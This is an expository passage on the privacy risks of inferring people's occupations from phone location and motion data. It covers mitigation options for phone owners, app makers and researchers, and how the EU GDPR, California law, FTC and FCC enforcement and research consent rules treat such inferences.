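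Average test results can miss leaks that affect only a few people. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data are privacy preserving* (2026) tested generators of medical records against a series of privacy attacks and reached the conclusion in its title. It measured the attacks by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. If an attack were certain about five in every 1,000 people whose records trained the generator and guessed about the rest, its AUC would be 0.5025. That is close to guessing, even though those five people would have no protection. Researchers who want to release synthetic logs should check the most unusual participants separately.

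### Controlled access

Researchers can also keep detailed logs in a secure computer system and let approved colleagues analyse them there. These colleagues sign an agreement not to identify anyone, the system records what they do, and staff check results before releasing them. The logs keep their full detail, so an analyst can still study 15-minute slots or rare jobs. This arrangement takes staff time, causes delays and limits independent checks, since anyone without approval has to trust the published results.

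Controlled access reduces both risks by limiting who can attempt an attack, but it doesn't make the data less revealing. Results are also harder to check when they are models. A table of average steps by occupation is easy to inspect, whereas a trained occupation classifier can be exported as one small file and used to label millions of phones elsewhere.

*Privacy Leakage* used a university computing cluster designed for sensitive data, then deleted each participant's raw data and the inferences drawn from them. Of these measures, only deletion protects against a future break-in or a change of policy, but it also prevents anyone from rerunning the analysis.

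### What each party can do

Phone owners have the most control over location data. If they deny location access to games and other apps that don't need it, those apps can't give brokers the coordinates that most directly reveal a workplace. Choosing approximate location usually hides which building the owner is in. Neither step recovers data already sold. Owners have much less control over motion data. Android's developer options include a switch that turns off the sensors for every app, but it also stops screen rotation and step counting. Owners can't install a tool like DySan themselves, because it has to intercept sensor data before other apps receive it, and ordinary apps can't do that. Google, Apple or a phone maker would have to build it in.

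An app maker can achieve more, because data that never leave the phone can't reach a broker. A step counter can send daily totals, and a weather app can request a forecast for a whole district. Removing advertising code, or at least turning off its location collection, stops other companies from getting coordinates through it. The developer loses some advertising income and the chance to reuse old data, but the main service can work as before. Filtering is worth considering when an app needs detailed motion data on a server. The developer should then train a new attack model on the filtered data before making users any promises about privacy.

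Researchers can publish totals with added noise and keep individual logs under controlled access. If they must release individual records, they can combine rare occupations, drop the streams that the research question doesn't need, and use daily totals if the timing doesn't matter. Before release, they should try to match people across weeks and to infer their jobs with a newly trained classifier, tested on people who weren't in the training data.

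Kounadi and Resch cite an experiment that recovered 79% of home addresses from a detailed map of points and still recovered 26% from a low-resolution version. They also warn against making a new randomised copy of the data for each team that requests it, because combining several copies can reveal the original positions. Giving every team the same copy avoids this without harming the research.

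## Does the law protect people against inferences?

Suppose a company buys three months of phone location data from a broker, with advertising IDs but no names. One phone is at a hospital for three 12-hour shifts a week, so the company labels its owner a nurse and sells the label to recruiters and landlords. European law probably covers each of these steps, but the owner may never find out about them. American law covers some of them, depending on where the owner lives, who sold the data and what the buyers do with the label.

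### When are data without names personal?

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies only to personal data. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage, a person is identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them, for example by singling them out. Anonymous data fall outside the law, which is why *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identifying data as legal rather than technical.

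The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, as the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. The Court held that pseudonymised data aren't always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people behind the codes. But it also held that the agency had to disclose Deloitte as a possible recipient when it collected the comments, because the agency itself could identify the people who wrote them. By the same reasoning, an app that knows its users isn't excused from telling them about a broker just because the broker receives codes instead of names.

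The company with the hospital data would have a weak case for comparing itself to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers people identified once someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give two examples close to this case. In one, an advertising firm receives no names but uses codes derived from people's devices to choose their ads, so the data are personal. In the other, an app's 24-hour location tracks reveal where a user lives and works. Even if a court required a name, the nurse's home address would often be enough to find it.

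The EDPB proposes three tests for anonymous data:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of details is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset, as the law firm William Fry summarises it.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

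Data are anonymous if they pass all three tests and need further analysis if they fail any of them. Most detailed location files would fail the first test, because a few points are enough to single out nearly everyone in them.

The third test covers only conclusions about a person that rely on that person's record. In the EDPB's example, a bank's old loan records show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new applicant who isn't in the records. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but the old records can still count as anonymous because the conclusion doesn't rely on any record of the applicant's. To check whether a conclusion relies on someone's record, the EDPB suggests removing the record and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Differential privacy is based on much the same comparison.

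Someone could therefore build a nurse classifier from anonymous data without the GDPR applying. The law applies once a company runs the classifier on a particular phone's data. It then governs collection, inference and use, since Article 4 also defines profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's economic situation, health or movements. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the nurse's interests, and it can't freely reuse data that an app collected for weather forecasts. The separate ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before an app reads information from a phone, but it governs only that step.

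According to the EDPB, the consultation on the guidelines closed on 30 October 2026. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR's definition of personal data. It would add to Article 4 that information isn't necessarily personal for one organisation just because another can identify the person. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *When data relate to us* that companies could then escape the law by claiming they can't re-identify anyone. It also argues that pseudonymisation never takes data outside the GDPR, which goes further than the Court did.

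The member states have rejected the Commission's definition. The Council of the EU announced their position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, as White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament had not yet agreed its own position then, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Once it does, Parliament, the Council and the Commission must negotiate a final text, so the old definition still applies in December 2026.

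For the company with the hospital data, the meaning of "identify" matters more than the new sentence. If singling out a phone is enough, the company's file is personal data with or without that sentence. If the company must be able to find a name, the Commission's wording would give it a better argument that the file isn't personal data, at least if it never looked up the home addresses.

### Occupation and the special categories

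Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of especially sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These data include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, but not occupation. The listed traits have long been grounds for discrimination or persecution, whereas most people state their jobs openly. Banks, insurers and tax offices also record occupations every day, and a ban would make that harder even with exceptions. These reasons for leaving out occupation are weaker for soldiers and sex workers, who may be at risk if their jobs are revealed.

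An occupation can still fall under Article 9 if it reveals something on the list. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required certain officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to appear online. The Court held that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation by deduction, and that Article 9 covers such data. By that reasoning, Article 9 should also cover the label "priest", which reveals a religion, and a record of weekly visits to a union office.

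The Court has since extended this to uncertain and mistaken inferences. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer may be buying them for someone else. So if the company mistakes the nurse's shifts for treatment and labels her a cancer patient, that label gets stronger protection than the correct label, "nurse".

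Article 9 may still protect the nurse because of the other places she visits. As the EDPB notes, the Court requires companies to treat a mixed dataset as sensitive if they can't process its parts separately. Three months of almost anyone's movements will include a visit to a clinic, a place of worship or a political event. On a strict reading, the company would need explicit consent or another exception to process the whole dataset. It is unclear how strictly regulators will apply this rule, since a strict reading would cover nearly all location data.

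Norway applies the GDPR although it isn't in the EU. In 2021 its regulator relied on Article 9 when it fined Grindr 65 million kroner for passing users' locations and advertising IDs to advertisers without valid consent. The regulator treated the fact that someone used Grindr as information about their sexual orientation, so nobody had to analyse the person's movements.

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that ban certain inferences. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, with limited exceptions, systems that use a person's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. Gait could count as biometric data, but occupation isn't on the list of prohibited inferences.

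### What the nurse can ask for

A company that gets someone's data from a third party normally has to inform the person within a month. It doesn't have to if informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. This company has the nurse's advertising ID but no email address, so it would probably rely on that exception. The GDPR gives her several other rights, but to use them she first has to find out which company to contact.

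| Right | What she could obtain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | The label, the source of the data and who received them | She may have to supply her advertising ID so that the company can find her record |
| Correction (Article 16) | A change to a false label | A probability is hard to prove wrong |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for example if the company had no legal basis | Buyers may already have copies |
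| Objection (Article 21) | An end to profiling for direct marketing, without giving a reason | For other purposes, the company can claim compelling grounds to continue |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Human review of a decision with serious effects | Most advertising has no such effect |

The right of access covers guesses as well as facts, because the Court counts opinions and assessments as personal data if they relate to the person (*EDPS v SRB*). Correcting a guess is harder than getting access to it. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that the right to correction didn't let the candidate replace wrong answers. If the company records that a woman is "80% likely to be a nurse", the figure may accurately state what its model calculated, even if she is a cleaner. She could argue that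 the label is inaccurate for the purpose of choosing tenants, but she has no clear right to demand a more reliable method. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would fill this gap.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If landlords mostly followed the company's label, the same reasoning could make the company responsible as well as the landlords. In 2025 the Court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

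Workers have found access requests useful against employers and platforms. Uber drivers used them to defend their employment rights, according to *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The article describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights. The proposal would let companies refuse requests they consider an abuse of the right for purposes other than data protection. An employer might refuse a request meant to support a claim for unpaid wages on this ground.

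### California

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act is unusual in explicitly counting inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's characteristics or behaviour. It also counts employment information and advertising IDs. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business can keep its method secret but must disclose inferences it generated itself to people who request their data, so the nurse could request the label if she lived in California.

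The law can still cover data after the names are removed. Data count as deidentified only if nobody could reasonably use them to infer information about a particular person or link them to that person. The business must also publicly promise not to re-identify anyone, and it must bind recipients by contract. A record with an advertising ID and a home address wouldn't qualify.

California treats location as sensitive if it places someone within a radius of 1,850 feet, or about 560 metres. People can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, but only if the business handles it to infer their characteristics. This right would therefore cover a company that uses location to guess someone's job, but not a map app that uses it only to give directions.

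The law gives Californians control mainly over how businesses use their information. A business doesn't need permission to draw an inference, so people have to opt out of the sale of their data or ask for deletion. Many small businesses are exempt. The main right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the person, so it may not cover data that the business bought. A separate law, the Delete Act, partly fills this gap. Since August 2026, registered data brokers have had to act on deletion requests that people submit once through a state website, and they must also delete inferences drawn from the data. People can add their advertising IDs to the request, which helps when a broker's records don't include names.

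### Federal Trade Commission orders

Elsewhere in the country, the FTC mostly relies on a general ban on unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

When the FTC sued Kochava, a location data broker, a judge in Idaho had to decide whether the possibility of an inference counts as an injury. In 2023 the judge dismissed the FTC's first complaint, partly because Kochava's coordinates revealed private facts only through inferences, which are often wrong. The FTC then added details of how Kochava linked phones to names and sorted people into categories, and in 2024 the judge let the case continue. The case settled in May 2026 without a judgment on whether the injury was real.

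The judge had a point about ambiguity, since a nurse's visits to a clinic can look like a patient's. But an uncertain inference can still do harm, because a landlord or insurer may act on it without checking. The Court of Justice avoids this problem by protecting sensitive inferences whether or not they're correct.

Under a 2024 FTC order, X-Mode, a data broker now called Outlogic, agreed to stop selling sensitive location data. In its complaint, the FTC objected to the company's sorting people into groups as well as to its selling coordinates, and so came close to treating the inference itself as unfair. For example, X-Mode had grouped people in the Columbus, Ohio, area for a clinical research company, based on their visits to certain medical specialists and then to a pharmacy or infusion centre.

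The FTC's order against Mobilewalla, finalised in January 2025, mainly concerns data collection. Mobilewalla had kept data from advertising auctions, including some in which it had not won the right to show an ad. The order bars it from collecting auction data for any purpose other than taking part in the auction. The FTC reasoned that people couldn't avoid the harm because they didn't know the company had their data.

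These orders, like the one against Gravy Analytics, bind only the companies named in them. They are also strictest about sensitive places such as hospitals, so they would protect the nurse better than an accountant in an office block.

### Rules for particular buyers and sellers

The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest in federal law to regulating how inferences are used. It requires companies that supply reports on people for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or tenancies to follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of such a report must tell the applicant, who can then see the report and dispute it. The company that labelled the nurse would probably have duties under the Act if it sold the label for screening tenants. Many brokers say that their data aren't for such decisions and forbid customers to use them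 that way. An applicant who never learns of the label can't show that a landlord ignored that ban. In 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator withdrew a proposal that would have brought many more brokers under the Act.

The Justice Department's bulk-data rule takes a different approach because it is meant to prevent foreign spying. Since April 2025 it has barred American companies from selling large amounts of sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies linked to them. For precise location data, the threshold is 1,000 devices within a year. The rule applies even if the seller has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted the data. This makes sense because an intelligence service may be able to identify people by matching the data with other records.

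The bulk-data rule also gives some occupations special protection. It applies to any amount of sensitive data that the seller markets as linked to current or recent government employees, including soldiers. A broker therefore can't legally sell even a short list of soldiers' phone locations to a Chinese company. But the rule governs only who receives the data, so it doesn't stop the broker from making the list or selling it to an American landlord. Other foreign buyers must promise not to resell the data to the listed countries, but the broker may find it hard to tell whether they keep that promise.

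Mobile operators have had a legal duty to protect customers' location data for much longer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces this duty, and in 2024 it fined the largest operators for selling access to locations without proper safeguards. Bode (2026) reports on the news site Techdirt that bounty hunters and a sheriff had used the access to track people. The FCC fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both companies argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial.

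On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the two companies by eight votes to one (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies*). The majority reasoned that the companies could still contest the fines because the FCC's orders didn't themselves oblige them to pay. The FCC keeps its power to issue fines, but operators now have more reason to wait for the government to sue. The fines also came six years after newspapers exposed the sales. The duty covers operators' own records, so it wouldn't have applied if an advertising SDK had collected the same coordinates from the same phone.

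### What does consent to a study cover?

People who join a sensing study agree to the uses that researchers describe, but later models may be able to infer much more from the same logs. In the United States, the Common Rule governs most federally funded research on people. If a study collects identifiable data, its consent form must state whether researchers may remove the identifiers and use or share the data for future studies without asking again. New studies of the data generally don't count as research on human subjects if the researchers can't readily identify the participants. A team could then train a model to infer people's jobs from a sleep study's motion logs without new consent or approval from an ethics committee.

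Ethics committees might decide differently if they tested whether the movement data itself identified people instead of checking that names had been removed. The Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and they could consider movement data when they do.

European law also leaves room for later studies. Recital 33 of the GDPR lets people consent to an area of research when researchers can't yet specify every purpose. Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, provided there are safeguards. The Digital Omnibus would add the GDPR's first definition of scientific research (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). The Commission's version doesn't exclude research with a commercial aim. If it becomes law, a company that develops occupation labels may find it easier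 to present its work as research.

Consent rules protect a study's participants, but not the people whose traits others later infer with the model. Under the Common Rule, ethics committees should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A committee reviewing an American version of WorkR would consider the harm to volunteers if their logs leaked, but wouldn't have to consider what a landlord might do with the finished classifier. This limit keeps committees from blocking research because they dislike its possible political consequences, but it also means nobody has to review the main risk of occupation inference before the model is released.

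Researchers could still ask participants more precise questions. Monteiro and colleagues found that ChatGPT users had different wishes for when a system makes an inference, when it stores it and when it passes it on. Some wanted to correct or remove a wrong inference, while others accepted a correct one but wanted to restrict who could use it. The study had only 18 participants, none of them in a sensing study, so its findings are a useful idea for consent forms rather than evidence of what volunteers want. A form could ask separately whether researchers may infer traits it doesn't list, keep the results and share a trained model. The last question matters most for people who might change their minds, because researchers can delete a volunteer's logs but can't recall every copy of a published model.
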